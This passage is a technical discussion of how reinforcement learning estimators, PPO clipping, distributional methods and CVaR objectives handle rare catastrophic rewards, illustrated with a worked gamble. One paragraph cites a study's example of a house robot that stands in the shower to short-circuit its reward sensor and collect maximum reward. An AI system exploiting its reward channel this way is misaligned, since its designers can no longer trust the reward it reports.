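These figures cover every distribution with the same variance, and the ordinary mean does much better than its guarantee in the test gamble. A single disaster keeps it below 0.5 for the first 20,000 tries, and the chance of at least one disaster reaches 99% after about 4,600 tries. The robust estimators need at least that long, because a disaster can't affect them until it happens. Their advantage is that they limit how much a few chance disasters can distort the estimate.

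### When a disaster starts to count

In the test gamble u is about 100,000, so the truncation level B_t reaches 10,000 when t is about 1,000 × L, which is 4,605 tries at δ = 0.01. The estimator counts every disaster before then as zero, which is even milder than clipping it to −1, and counts every later one in full. The early omissions raise the average by about 46,000/n, so the bias is 4.6 points after 10,000 tries and less than half a point after 100,000. If the truncation level were fixed at 100, the estimate would stay near 0.999 however many tries were made.

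For a disaster with probability p, the level reaches the full loss after about L/p tries. The size of the loss cancels out because a larger loss also raises u. A one-in-a-million disaster starts to count toward the estimate after about 4.6 million tries.

L/p is also roughly the number of tries the agent needs for a probability of 1 − δ of seeing the disaster at least once. Lugosi and Mendelson use this fact to show that no estimator can do much better in general. They compare two distributions that almost always produce zero, but one occasionally produces +c and the other −c. A sample containing only zeros looks the same under both, so any estimator must be wrong about at least one of them.

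The next table gives the estimates for a run in which every thousandth try is a disaster, with δ = 0.01 and the correct values of u and σ².

| Tries | Ordinary mean | Truncated mean | Median of means | Catoni's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −9.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −6.1 |
| 10,000 | −9.0 | −5.0 | 1.0 | −8.2 |
| 100,000 | −9.0 | −8.6 | −10.1 | −8.9 |

The median of means takes the longest to respond. At δ = 0.01 it splits the tries into 37 blocks, and it returns exactly 1 if at least 19 of them contain no disaster. A block with fewer than 693 tries is more likely than not to contain no disaster, so the estimator usually returns 1 until it has about 26,000 tries in total. It needs about 43,000 tries for its estimate to fall below 0.5 with 99% probability.

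The number of blocks must also stay fixed while their size grows. If a program instead kept adding blocks of 100 tries, about 90% of them would contain no disaster, and the median would remain at 1 however much data it collected. The estimate would be permanently biased, like the Huber mean at a low threshold.

The truncated mean depends on an assumed mean squared payoff, u, and Catoni's estimator on an assumed variance. Both quantities come mostly from the disaster. Without it, the mean squared payoff of the risky action would be 1 instead of 100,000. A designer who has seen only ordinary payoffs might set u = 1, and the truncation level would then take 460 million tries to reach 10,000. The same mistake affects Catoni's estimator less, because ψ keeps growing with the size of the loss. With an assumed variance of 1, its estimate for the risky action falls below 0.5 after about 23,500 tries.

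### Guarantees for bandits and reinforcement learning

Theorists usually judge such methods by regret, the total average reward that the agent gives up by not always choosing the best action. Bubeck and colleagues' agent adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the action with the highest sum. With finite variance, the number of times it picks a worse action grows at most in proportion to

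(u/Δ²) × ln(number of rounds)

where Δ is the difference between the two means. This growth rate is the same as for bounded payoffs.

In the test gamble, u/Δ² is about 1,100. Over a million rounds, multiplying this by the natural logarithm of the number of rounds gives about 15,000 risky choices, or 15 disasters, before the theorem's further constant factor. An agent can therefore satisfy an excellent regret bound and still suffer many disasters while it learns. Bubeck and colleagues also prove that the bound is close to the best possible. Their hard cases resemble the test gamble in that payoffs are usually zero and occasionally very large, and the actions differ slightly in how often the large payoff occurs.

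Tasks with many steps need a limit on each update instead of each payoff. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proposes skipping an update if the gradient is longer than a radius that grows with the number of updates t. If the radius equals t, the agent in the test gamble ignores disasters for about 10,000 updates and then learns from them in full. When the rewards have finite variance, the mean squared error of the value estimates falls at least as fast as 1/√T over T updates, and almost as fast as 1/T under a further condition on the features.

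The experiments in that work resemble the test gamble with its signs reversed. The added noise averaged zero but had infinite variance, with frequent small losses and rare, enormous gains. An agent that always discarded the gains would have undervalued every state. Ordinary TD learning often produced huge errors, while the version with the growing radius converged. The method keeps the weights of the value function within a fixed distance of zero (30 in the experiments), so the designer must know a bound on the true values in advance, though not on the worst single reward.

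*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks with states and fixed-length episodes. Its algorithm counts a loss as zero if it exceeds a threshold, which is set for each state and action and rises roughly with the expected number of visits. The algorithm also subtracts a bonus from the estimated loss, and this bonus is larger for actions the agent seldom takes, so the agent keeps exploring them. If the losses have finite variance, regret over T episodes grows roughly as √T even when an adversary changes the losses over time, and only as a power of log T when the losses follow a fixed distribution.

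If the agent also has to learn how its actions change the state, Chen and colleagues add the condition that the average loss must not be negative when all losses above any chosen level count as zero. The test gamble fails this condition because the risky action has an average "loss" of −0.999 when the disaster counts as zero. Adding 1 to every loss fixes the problem and preserves the ranking of policies when episodes have a fixed length. *Quantile of Means* (2026) similarly requires that losses never be negative for its regret bound to extend to heavy-tailed losses of unknown finite variance.

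*Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* (2026) still uses the growing truncation level, applying it to several agents that choose jointly, and notes that the median of means or a method like Catoni's would also work. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2025) uses Catoni's estimator where payoffs depend on information that the agent sees before it chooses. For bandits whose average payoffs are linear in d features, *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) proves that worst-case regret grows at least as fast as d√T when the variance is finite, and faster in T when it is infinite.

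### Heavy-tailed gradients in PPO

These guarantees depend on limits that loosen over time, whereas the limits in PPO programs usually stay fixed. To find out what PPO's limits do in practice, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, measured how heavy-tailed the gradients were on eight simulated robot tasks. The gradients at the first update of each round became more heavy-tailed as training went on, because of the advantages, mainly the negative ones. Later updates on the same batch made the tails heavier still, because the ratios between new and old action probabilities also took extreme values.

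Garg and colleagues conclude that ratio clipping, value clipping and gradient clipping help mainly by offsetting these heavy tails. These methods reduced the heavy tails caused by reusing a batch but did not change the extreme advantages. Also clipping negative advantages, with a threshold tuned for each task, improved performance on five of the eight tasks.

They then removed all three kinds of clipping and combined gradients with a geometric median of means. This method splits a batch into blocks, averages the gradients in each, and finds the point with the smallest total distance to these averages. On seven of the eight tasks, it performed nearly as well as standard PPO and clearly better than PPO without clipping.

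Both changes could be dangerous in the test gamble. Suppose the policy picks each action half the time and the baseline is correct. If every advantage below −100 counts as −100, the risky action has an average advantage of about 5.1, compared with 4.8 for the safe action, so training favours the risky action. Only a threshold below about −495 would prevent this.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 risky and 1,000 safe choices contains one disaster and is split evenly into eight blocks. The risky action looks slightly better than the safe one in seven blocks and much worse in the block with the disaster. The ordinary average across the blocks therefore favours the safe action, while the median favours the risky one. More training doesn't change this if the block size stays the same, because each update computes a new median that doesn't include the disasters earlier medians left out.

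This problem could not show up in the robot tasks if their extreme advantages were mostly errors. Garg and colleagues found two signs that they were. The tails of the returns grew only slightly heavier during training, and the value network tended to overestimate actions with negative advantages.

### The argument that an outlier is noise

The case for discarding extreme rewards in general needs several premises:

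1. The reward lies far outside the range of the others.
2. A reward that extreme is more likely to come from a fault than from the task itself.
3. A faulty reward contains no useful information.
4. The agent should therefore shrink or discard rewards according to their size.

The first premise is easy to check, but every genuine rare disaster satisfies it. The second is a claim about how often faults and disasters happen in a particular task, and either could produce a heavy tail. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models to reason together, treats its heavy-tailed rewards as noisy. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), by contrast, mentions large, sparse rewards as a prominent issue in reinforcement learning.

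Even if most extreme readings are errors, it doesn't follow that an agent should discard them. Suppose a sensor reports a reward of −10,000 for a risky action once in a thousand tries, and a fraction q of these reports are real. If the payoff is otherwise +1, the risky action has a true mean of about 1 − 10q. A safe action that pays 0.5 is better whenever q is above 5%, so the agent should avoid the risky action even if 90% of the reports are glitches.

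The third premise fails when faults depend on where the agent is. If a sensor breaks under heavy vibration, its false readings still indicate that the machine is under strain. Faults can also repeat so regularly that they never look like outliers. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The false reward is the same on every visit, so no robust average would remove it.

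Everitt and colleagues prove that if rewards can be corrupted arbitrarily, no agent can reliably learn the true rewards from the observed ones. Every possible set of true rewards has an opposite set that corruption could make look identical. In the worst case, every agent loses at least half as much reward as the worst possible agent.

Even a limit on the share of corrupt samples does not always make it possible to distinguish real disasters from corruption. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) estimates each average reward with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of the most extreme samples at both ends. With genuine data, the trimmed fraction can shrink as the sample grows, but to withstand a fixed fraction of corrupt samples, it must stay at least as large as that fraction. Suppose an attacker changes 0.1% of the payoffs of a harmless action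 from +1 to −10,000. The data then look just like genuine data from the test gamble, but the harmless action's true mean is 1 and the gamble's is −9.001. Any single estimate must be wrong by at least five points in one of the two cases.

Telling a glitch from a crash therefore requires information other than the reward. After a real crash the car stops or the robot is damaged, while after a glitch the next observations are normal. Engineers can also inspect the machine or repeat the situation in a simulator.

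A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. Suppose real crashes happen once in 10,000 trips, each sensor reports a false crash once in 1,000 trips, and neither misses a real one. With only one sensor, a reported crash is real about 9% of the time, but with two, a crash that both report is real about 99% of the time.

Everitt and colleagues show formally that if an agent can observe a state's reward from more than 2q other states, and at most q of those observations are corrupt, a majority vote finds the true reward. One trusted observation is also enough, such as one made from a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensors. The same difficulty arises when the reward comes from human preference labels and some of them are corrupt.

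## Distributional reinforcement learning and the tail

The estimators above reduce all the outcomes of an action to one number. Distributional reinforcement learning instead estimates the whole distribution of returns. Cho, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Bellman Unbiasedness*, write that this allows safer decisions because the agent can take various risks into account. But a program can store only an approximation of the distribution, and that approximation can leave out rare disasters. One of the most widely used approximations leaves out the disaster in the test gamble.

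### Bins, quantiles and expectiles

C51 learns a probability for each of its fixed bins. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this method learns the exact average returns if every return lies within the range of the bins. C51's usual range is far too narrow to cover the test gamble's returns.

QR-DQN, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It estimates m quantiles, where a quantile is the value below which a stated fraction of outcomes falls. The fractions, or levels, are

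τᵢ = (2i − 1) / 2m, for i = 1, 2, …, m

Each quantile represents an equal share of the probability, so the estimated mean is the plain average of the quantiles. With the usual 200 quantiles, the levels go from 0.25% to 99.75% in steps of 0.5 percentage points.

An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes a quantile level as input and outputs the quantile at that level. The program samples levels at random, both for training and for choosing actions.

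Expectiles generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. The expectile at level τ minimises a squared error that weights outcomes above the estimate by τ and outcomes below it by 1 − τ, so the expectile at τ = ½ is the mean.

### The quantile TD update

When the agent moves from state s to s′ and receives reward r, quantile TD learning forms m targets, r + γθ(s′, j), one for each quantile estimate at the next state. It then updates each estimate at s:

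θ(s, i) ← θ(s, i) + α [ τᵢ − share of targets below θ(s, i) ]

The update uses only the sign of each TD error, so it depends on how many targets lie below the estimate, not on how far below they are. The bracketed term is always between −1 and 1, so no outcome can move an estimate by more than α.

In the test gamble the episode ends after one step, and every target equals the payoff. An estimate between −10,000 and 1 rises by ατ after an ordinary payoff and falls by α(1 − τ) after a disaster. Its average change per try is

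α (τ − 0.001)

If the quantile level τ is above 0.1%, the estimate rises to +1. With 200 quantiles, even the lowest level is above 0.1%, so every quantile ends up at +1. The estimated mean is then +1, so the agent gambles however bad the disaster is.

The lowest level drops below 0.1% only with 501 or more quantiles. With exactly 501, the lowest quantile falls to −10,000. It represents 1/501 of the probability, about twice the disaster's true share, so the estimated mean overshoots:

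(500 × 1 − 10,000) / 501 ≈ −19

In effect, the agent rounds the probability of the disaster to the nearest multiple of 1/m.

| Quantiles | Lowest level | Probability given to the disaster | Estimated mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25% | 0 | 1 |
| 501 | 0.0998% | 0.20% | −19.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.10% | −9.0 |
| 1,499 | 0.033% | 0.067% | −5.7 |
| 1,501 | 0.033% | 0.133% | −12.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.10% | −9.0 |

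A one-in-a-million disaster would require more than 500,000 quantiles.

Rounding can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose an action gives a reward of −100 with probability 0.26% and +1 otherwise. Its true average is 0.74, which is better than a safe action that always gives 0.5. An agent with 200 quantiles rounds the probability up to 0.5%, estimates an average of 0.495, and chooses the safe action.

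Bounded updates also make learning slow when a loss is large. With 1,000 quantiles, the lowest one must fall below −499 before the estimated mean drops below 0.5. At α = 0.01 this takes about 100 million tries, which include about 100,000 disasters. An ordinary TD agent with the same step size lowers its estimate by 100 after a single disaster. Quantile TD learning can use much larger steps, and at α = 10 the lowest quantile reaches −499 in about 100,000 tries.

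### How large the bias can be

Rowland and colleagues prove a limit on the bias of quantile TD learning once it has converged. If all rewards lie between Rmin and Rmax, the estimated mean differs from the true value by at most

(Rmax − Rmin) / ( 2m (1 − γ)² )

The bound shrinks as the number of quantiles grows. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the wider range of returns compared with rewards, and the other comes from errors that accumulate from state to state.

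For a single step, γ can be set to zero, and with 200 quantiles the bound for the test gamble is then 25, while the actual error is 10. With 501 quantiles the bound is 9.98 and the actual error is 9.96, so the bound is nearly exact when the lowest quantile level is just below the probability of the disaster. At γ = 0.99, the bound for 200 quantiles is about 250,000, which is too loose to be useful.

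A more general version of the bound treats rewards beyond the outermost levels separately. For 200 quantiles, it consists entirely of the disaster's missing contribution to the mean:

0.001 × (1 + 10,000) = 10.001

This is exactly the error that the agent makes.

Rowland and colleagues also show that the bias vanishes as m grows, if the rewards have finite means. They found tens of quantiles were generally enough in practice, but that finding comes from tasks without rare disasters.

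### Tests with noisy rewards

Their main experiment compared ordinary TD learning with a 128-quantile version on nine small problems. The problems combined three kinds of transition (a fixed cycle of ten states, and sparse or dense random transitions among 20 states) with three kinds of reward (fixed, normally distributed and exponentially distributed). Each method made 1,000 updates, and the researchers averaged the squared error over 1,000 runs for each of 40 step sizes.

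With the best step sizes, the quantile method estimated average returns more accurately than TD learning in all eight problems that involved chance. TD learning was far more accurate in the one problem that did not, because it can correct a large error in one step.

These results show that an agent can benefit from learning quantiles even if it only needs the mean. But the normal noise was symmetric, as was the infinite-variance noise (from a t-distribution) in the earlier comparison, so ignoring the extremes on both sides did little harm to the average. The exponential rewards were skewed towards large gains. None of the problems had a rare large loss without an equally likely large gain. If one had included a one-in-a-thousand disaster, it would have occurred only once on average in a run of 1,000 updates, and its probability of 0.1% is below the lowest of the 128 quantile levels, 0.39%.

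Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues ran a more relevant test, in which an agent chose between two paths. The rewards on one path had a long tail of gains, while those on the other had a long tail of losses and a lower average. The quantile agent learned to take the worse path because its quantiles did not capture the tails. A version of C51 with bins at 0, 1 and 2 made the same mistake, while an expectile agent chose correctly.

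They also give an example with a rare reward instead of a rare disaster. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/(4m) and otherwise nothing, while another always gives half the first action's average reward. All m quantiles of the first action's reward are zero, so the agent prefers the second action.

### The quantile Huber loss

QR-DQN and IQN programs usually train with a smoothed version of the quantile loss. For an error u, the target minus the estimate, this quantile Huber loss is

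|τ − 1[u < 0]| × Huber(u)

where 1[u < 0] is 1 if the target lies below the estimate and 0 otherwise. This is the ordinary Huber loss with different weights on the two sides. The size of an error now matters up to the threshold κ, so the agent no longer learns exact quantiles.

For the risky action, the estimate q at level τ settles where the upward and downward updates balance:

τ × 0.999 × (1 − q) = (1 − τ) × 0.001 × κ

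At the lowest of 200 quantile levels, an outcome below the estimate has 399 times the weight of one above it. With κ = 1, this weighting lowers the lowest quantile's estimate from 1 to 0.60, but the average over all levels falls only to 0.994.

| Threshold κ | Lowest of 200 estimates | Estimated mean | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile loss | 1 | 1 | Risky |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.994 | Risky |
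| 80 | −31 | 0.499 | Safe |
| 1,600 | −638 | −9.0 | Safe |
| 10,001 or more | −2,853 | −54 | Safe |

The agent starts to choose correctly at a threshold κ of about 80, compared with 499.5 for the ordinary Huber loss, because the low quantile levels weight bad outcomes so heavily. As κ rises further, the estimates turn from quantiles into expectiles, whose average is about −54, so the estimated mean does not converge to the true one. The two match at around κ = 1,600, but that value would change with a different disaster or number of quantiles.

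*A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (2024) points out that several distributional methods fix κ at 1 and neglect its effect. That effect depends on the units of the reward, as it does with the ordinary Huber loss. Dividing all rewards by 100 while keeping κ = 1 leads the agent to make the right choice in the test gamble.

### Why quantiles cannot be updated exactly

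So far the disaster has happened in a single step. In longer tasks, the agent calculates the quantiles for one state from its quantile estimates for the next, and this introduces another error.

A set of statistics is Bellman closed if the statistics for the next states, together with the rewards and the discount factor, are enough to calculate the same statistics for the current state. The mean is Bellman closed, which is why ordinary TD learning can store one number per state. So is the mean together with the variance. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues prove that, among finite sets of statistics that are averages of some function of the return, only sets equivalent to moments have this property. (Moments are the averages of the return, its square, its cube and so on.)

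When distributions are mixed, the quantiles of the mixture generally cannot be calculated from the quantiles of the original distributions. Cho and colleagues illustrate this with the median and prove that storing extra statistics alongside the quantiles can't solve the problem.

An example by Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues shows how a small omission can cause a large error. The first state leads to state A slightly less than half the time and to state B otherwise. A pays 1 and B pays −1, except that each occasionally pays 0, with a probability just below the lowest quantile level. The true median at the first state is 0, because the occasional zeros keep the chance of −1 below one half. The agent's estimates for A and B omit the zeros, so it estimates the median as −1 before discounting. Such errors can occur with any number of quantiles, because the zeros can always be rare enough to be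 missed, but the average error over all levels shrinks as the number of quantiles grows.

The consequences are more serious when the risk is repeated. Suppose an agent with 200 quantiles must take the risky action at every step, at γ = 0.99, and the task continues after a disaster. The true value is about −900. The chance of at least one disaster in the next 100 steps is 9.5%, and any such disaster brings the return below −3,500. At least 19 of the 200 true quantiles therefore lie below −3,500. If the agent learned its quantiles from complete returns, they would clearly reflect this risk, and its estimated mean would be close to −900.

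Quantile TD learning builds the distribution one step at a time. If all the estimates for the next state equal v, the target is 1 + 0.99v with probability 99.9%, so every quantile moves to that value, and the estimates eventually settle at +100. The agent ignores a one-in-a-thousand risk at each step and never learns that these risks add up to almost 10% over 100 steps. Its error is 10.001/(1 − γ), or about 1,000 points, which equals the general bound for this case.

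The minimum is a possible alternative. It is Bellman closed, because the worst possible return from a state depends only on the rewards and the worst possible returns from the next states. But Cho and colleagues note that nobody can estimate it from samples without bias. In the test gamble, for example, the lowest observed payoff is +1 until the first disaster.

### Expectiles and imputed samples

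Expectiles give more information about the disaster because they depend on its size. For the risky action, the expectile is about −901 at 1%, −9.001 at 50% and 0.90 at 99%. An agent that acts on the 50% expectile makes the right choice. However, updates are again proportional to the error, so a single disaster causes a huge update.

Expectiles are also not Bellman closed in general, and the agent should not treat them as sampled returns. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues did so on a 15-state chain in which each step forward had a 5% chance of sending the agent back to the start. The expectiles collapsed towards a single value, and the errors grew with distance from the goal.

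Their solution is an imputation step. Before each update, the program looks for a set of sample returns whose expectiles match those stored for the next state, and it uses these samples as targets. This greatly reduced the error on the chain, and a similar step greatly reduced the error of estimates trained with the quantile Huber loss.

They then built ER-DQN, an agent with 11 expectiles, and tested it on 57 Atari games with three runs per game. It had a substantially higher mean score than QR-DQN with 200 quantiles. They suggest that learning the correct mean may be part of the reason, but they did not isolate that effect.

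In a multi-step version of the gamble, 11 samples would be too few. To match the expectile at 1%, at least one of 11 equally weighted samples would have to be −901 or lower. The other ten would then have to average about 80 to keep the mean at −9, which is impossible when the expectile at 99% is only 0.90. The result that expectile agents learn exact means assumes that the program can find matching samples, and a rare disaster can violate this assumption.

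### Sampling the levels

IQN has no fixed lowest level because it samples levels at random, and a sample can be arbitrarily close to zero. But only about one sample in a thousand falls below 0.1%. Even if the network has learned every quantile of the risky action perfectly, an agent that averages 32 sampled levels will miss the disaster in about 97% of its decisions and estimate the mean at +1. In most of the remaining 3%, one sample is −10,000 and the estimate is about −312. The estimates average −9.001 over many decisions, but the agent acts on each estimate separately, so it takes the risky action about 97% of the time. It would need about 700 samples per decision to include the disaster in its estimate more often than not.

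IQN can also lose the spread of a distribution during training. In *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained it on a chain of four states whose final reward came, with equal probability, from a bell curve centred on −2 or one centred on 2. The learned distribution had narrowed by the time the estimates reached the first state. They warn that the Huber version of the loss makes the problem worse and that the distribution may collapse towards its mean.

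They correct this by shifting the targets. In one version, the shift at level τ is

ε (2τ − 1)

which lowers the low quantiles and raises the high ones. Their method outperformed other quantile methods in risk-sensitive navigation and on Atari games. But the shifts average zero, so if every quantile of the risky action is at +1, the correction widens the distribution and leaves the estimated mean at +1.

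### Recent theory on extreme quantiles

Adding quantiles reduces the rounding error, but the outermost levels then depend on rarer events. Research in 2026 has measured how much harder this makes them to learn. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove that with a suitably decreasing step size, the largest error in any of the m quantiles after T updates is at most proportional to

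√(m / T)

apart from logarithmic factors. To keep this guarantee at the same level while tracking disasters ten times rarer, an agent needs about ten times as many quantiles and ten times as many updates. Cheng and colleagues show that an extreme quantile receives only a weak pull towards its correct value, though its updates are also less noisy, which partly compensates.

*Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) studies a different method, which first estimates a model of the task from n samples of every action in every state. If rewards near the ends of their range are not too rare, all the quantile errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, regardless of the number of quantiles, m. If such rewards become vanishingly rare, the average error still shrinks at that rate, but the error in the worst quantile can grow roughly as √m. Cheng and Zhang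 construct a two-state task in which no method can avoid this growth, apart from logarithmic factors. In such a task, the estimated mean can remain accurate while the lowest quantile is unreliable, because each quantile contributes only 1/m of the mean.

Neither analysis covers the test gamble, because both assume that every reward between the lowest and the highest is possible, and the risky action never gives a reward between −10,000 and 1. Within that gap, for a given step size, the average change in an estimate depends only on the difference between its quantile level and the 0.1% probability of the −10,000 reward. With 501 quantiles, the lowest level differs from 0.1% by about 0.0002 percentage points. At a constant step size of 0.01, the lowest estimate, moving at its average rate, would need about 500 billion tries to get from +1 to −10,000.

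*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics* (2026) restricts part of its bias analysis to quantile levels between δ and 1 − δ, for some small δ, and describes these as the most relevant in practice. A disaster with a probability below δ falls outside that range.

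## Risk-sensitive objectives and caps on high returns

Some designers train agents on an objective that gives bad outcomes more weight than they have in the average return. One way to do this is to cap the agent's high returns. The cap resembles reward clipping, but it increases the influence of rare disasters on what the agent learns instead of reducing it, because it leaves low returns unchanged.

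### Three objectives

The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the return at the upper edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

VaR_α(R) = smallest z for which P(R ≤ z) ≥ α

CVaR is the average over that worst fraction:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_x(R) dx

In the test gamble, the worst 1% of the risky action's outcomes consists of the disaster, with probability 0.1%, and ordinary payoffs for the other 0.9%. Its CVaR at 1% is therefore

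(0.001 × (−10,000) + 0.009 × 1) / 0.01 = −999.1

The risky action's CVaR is −9.001, its mean, at α = 100% and −10,000 at α = 0.1%. The safe action's CVaR is 0.5 at every level, so an agent that maximises CVaR chooses the safe action. VaR is much less useful here. The risky action's VaR at 1% is +1, because the disaster makes up only a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes, so an agent that maximised VaR at this level would choose the risky action however large the loss was.

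The entropic objective uses an exponential instead of a cut-off:

−(1/β) ln E[exp(−βR)]

A larger β makes the agent more averse to risk. The risky action's value is −16.2 at β = 0.0001, −3,137 at β = 0.001 and −9,309 at β = 0.01. Like the squashed returns discussed earlier, this value is a certainty equivalent, but the exponential gets steeper as losses grow, while the squashing function gets flatter. The exponential applies to the whole return, whereas Shen and colleagues apply their curve to each TD error. The right β depends on the units of the reward, but CVaR's ranking of actions doesn't, since dividing all rewards by 1,000 also divides every CVaR by 1,000.

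### Capping from above and from below

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, start from another standard formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − R, 0)] }

The term max(η − R, 0) equals η − min(R, η). For a fixed threshold η, the policy therefore affects the formula only through E[min(R, η)], the average return after capping each return at η.

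Mead and colleagues prove that a single cap is enough if it is the right one. Let π* be the policy with the highest CVaR at level α, and let C be the VaR of its return at that level. Then any policy that maximises the average of min(R, C) also has the highest possible CVaR. The proof writes the average capped return of a policy π as an integral over its quantiles and splits it at α:

E[min(R, C)] = ∫₀^α min(VaR_x(π), C) dx + ∫_α^1 min(VaR_x(π), C) dx

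Capping never raises a return, so the first integral is at most α times the CVaR of π, and hence at most α times the CVaR of π*. The second integral is at most (1 − α)C. The policy π* reaches both limits because its quantiles are no higher than C below level α and no lower than C above it. Any other policy with the same average capped return must also reach both limits, so its CVaR equals that of π*.

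We can't use the test gamble to show what a cap adds, because the safe action already has the better mean. If the ordinary payoff were +20 instead, the risky action would have the better mean, but its CVaR at 1% would still be −982. The best CVaR policy is to play safe in both versions, so C is 0.5 under the theorem.

| Treatment of returns | Average of the risky action, ordinary payoff +1 | Choice | Average of the risky action, ordinary payoff +20 | Choice |
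|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9.0 | Safe | 9.98 | Risky |
| Cap at 0.5 | −9.5 | Safe | −9.5 | Safe |
| Floor at −1 | 0.998 | Risky | 19.98 | Risky |

Capping returns at C means the agent can raise its average only by improving returns below C. The capped return, min(R, C), is a concave function of the return R, so it makes the agent cautious. A floor is convex and makes the agent risk-seeking. Reward clipping imposes both limits, but the floor is the one that matters for a rare disaster, because with a floor of −1, a return of −10,000 counts the same as −1 and the agent gains nothing by avoiding the larger loss.

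The theorem is about the return of a whole episode. Capping each reward separately would be a different objective, since an agent can exceed any total through many small gains. To give the agent feedback at every step, Mead and colleagues use an adjusted reward

min(Rₜ, C) − min(Rₜ₋₁, C)

where Rₜ is the running total after step t. If the cap is 5 and the rewards are 3, 4 and −6, the running totals are 3, 7 and 1, and the adjusted rewards are 3, 2 and −4. The final loss counts as 4 instead of 6 because the first two points only remove the surplus above the cap.

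### CVaR after reward clipping

A risk-averse objective can't recover information that clipping has already removed. With rewards clipped to [−1, 1], the risky action's CVaR at 1% is

(0.001 × (−1) + 0.009 × 1) / 0.01 = 0.8

and the agent prefers it to the safe 0.5.

Lowering α below 0.4% would make this agent choose the safe option. But it would then also refuse a gamble whose rare loss really is 1, even though that gamble averages 0.998, almost twice the safe payoff. Clipping makes the rewards of the two gambles identical, so no objective calculated from clipped rewards can treat them differently.

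CVaR can help if the training program has shrunk the loss without flattening it completely. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million disaster, the Stable-Baselines3 wrapper kept only 1% of the loss of 10 million, and an agent that maximised the mean gambled. CVaR at 1% gives the tail 100 times as much weight, which lowers the estimate to about −9, so the agent plays safe. The correction is crude because CVaR gives the same extra weight to losses that the wrapper hasn't shrunk.

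Approximations in the value network cause the same problem. If an agent represents the risky action's return with 200 quantiles and all of them equal +1, the CVaR it calculates is +1 at every risk level.

### Blindness to success

The standard way to train a policy on CVaR is to run a batch of N episodes and learn only from the worst αN. If q is the VaR of the batch, the update is

(1/αN) × sum over episodes with R ≤ q of (R − q) · ∇ log π(actions)

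Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that α is often between 1% and 5%, so at least 95% of the data is wasted. They also describe a problem they call "blindness to success", in which the update discards high-return episodes whether the agent was lucky or did something clever.

In their guarded maze, for example, the agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and receives 16 for reaching the goal. The short path leads through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the best average return, but a longer path has the best CVaR at 5%. During training on CVaR, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned to prefer the long path.

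In most updates, in fact, it learned nothing at all. The worst episodes were those in which the agent wandered about without meeting the guard or reaching the goal, and they all had a return of exactly −32. When every return in the worst fraction is the same, R − q is zero for each of them and the gradient vanishes. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if the worst fraction β of returns is identical and β is larger than α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

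n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With batches of 400 episodes, α = 5% and β = 25%, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

Flat tails also occur in the test gamble. Suppose the agent takes each action half the time in batches of 400, with α = 1%. About 82% of batches contain no disaster, and in these the four worst returns are all 0.5, so the gradient is zero. The other 18% push the agent strongly away from the risky action. Learning is slow, but batches without a disaster don't push the agent towards the gamble, whereas they would if it were maximising the mean.

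As a remedy, Greenberg and colleagues start training at α = 100% and gradually lower it to the target over the first 80% of the updates, so that early training includes the agent's successes. They also use a sampler that makes difficult conditions, such as a costly guard, more common in training. In the maze, the agent learned to take the short path with the gradual schedule alone, and it did not learn from its successes with the sampler alone. With both, it learned to take the long path.

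They also tested a driving game in which the agent follows an erratic car that brakes hard on 0.2% of its moves. With α = 1%, the combined method cut the CVaR cost by 28% and avoided the rare accidents that an agent trained on the mean had. The standard CVaR agent had a worse CVaR than the agent trained on the mean. Engineers can use the sampler only if they can control at least some of the training conditions.

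### Training with a return cap

Return capping keeps every episode. Each round of Mead and colleagues' algorithm has five steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy.
2. Cap their returns at C.
3. Update the policy and the value function with PPO, using the capped returns.
4. Calculate the VaR of the uncapped returns and move C part of the way towards it.
5. Raise C to a fixed minimum if it has fallen below it.

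The minimum on the cap prevents another kind of flat gradient. A poor policy has a low VaR, and if the cap fell that far, most returns would exceed it and be reduced to the same value. The CVaR of any known policy is a valid minimum, because it can't exceed the best achievable CVaR, which can't exceed the VaR of the policy that achieves it. Mead and colleagues often set the minimum to the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, or slightly higher.

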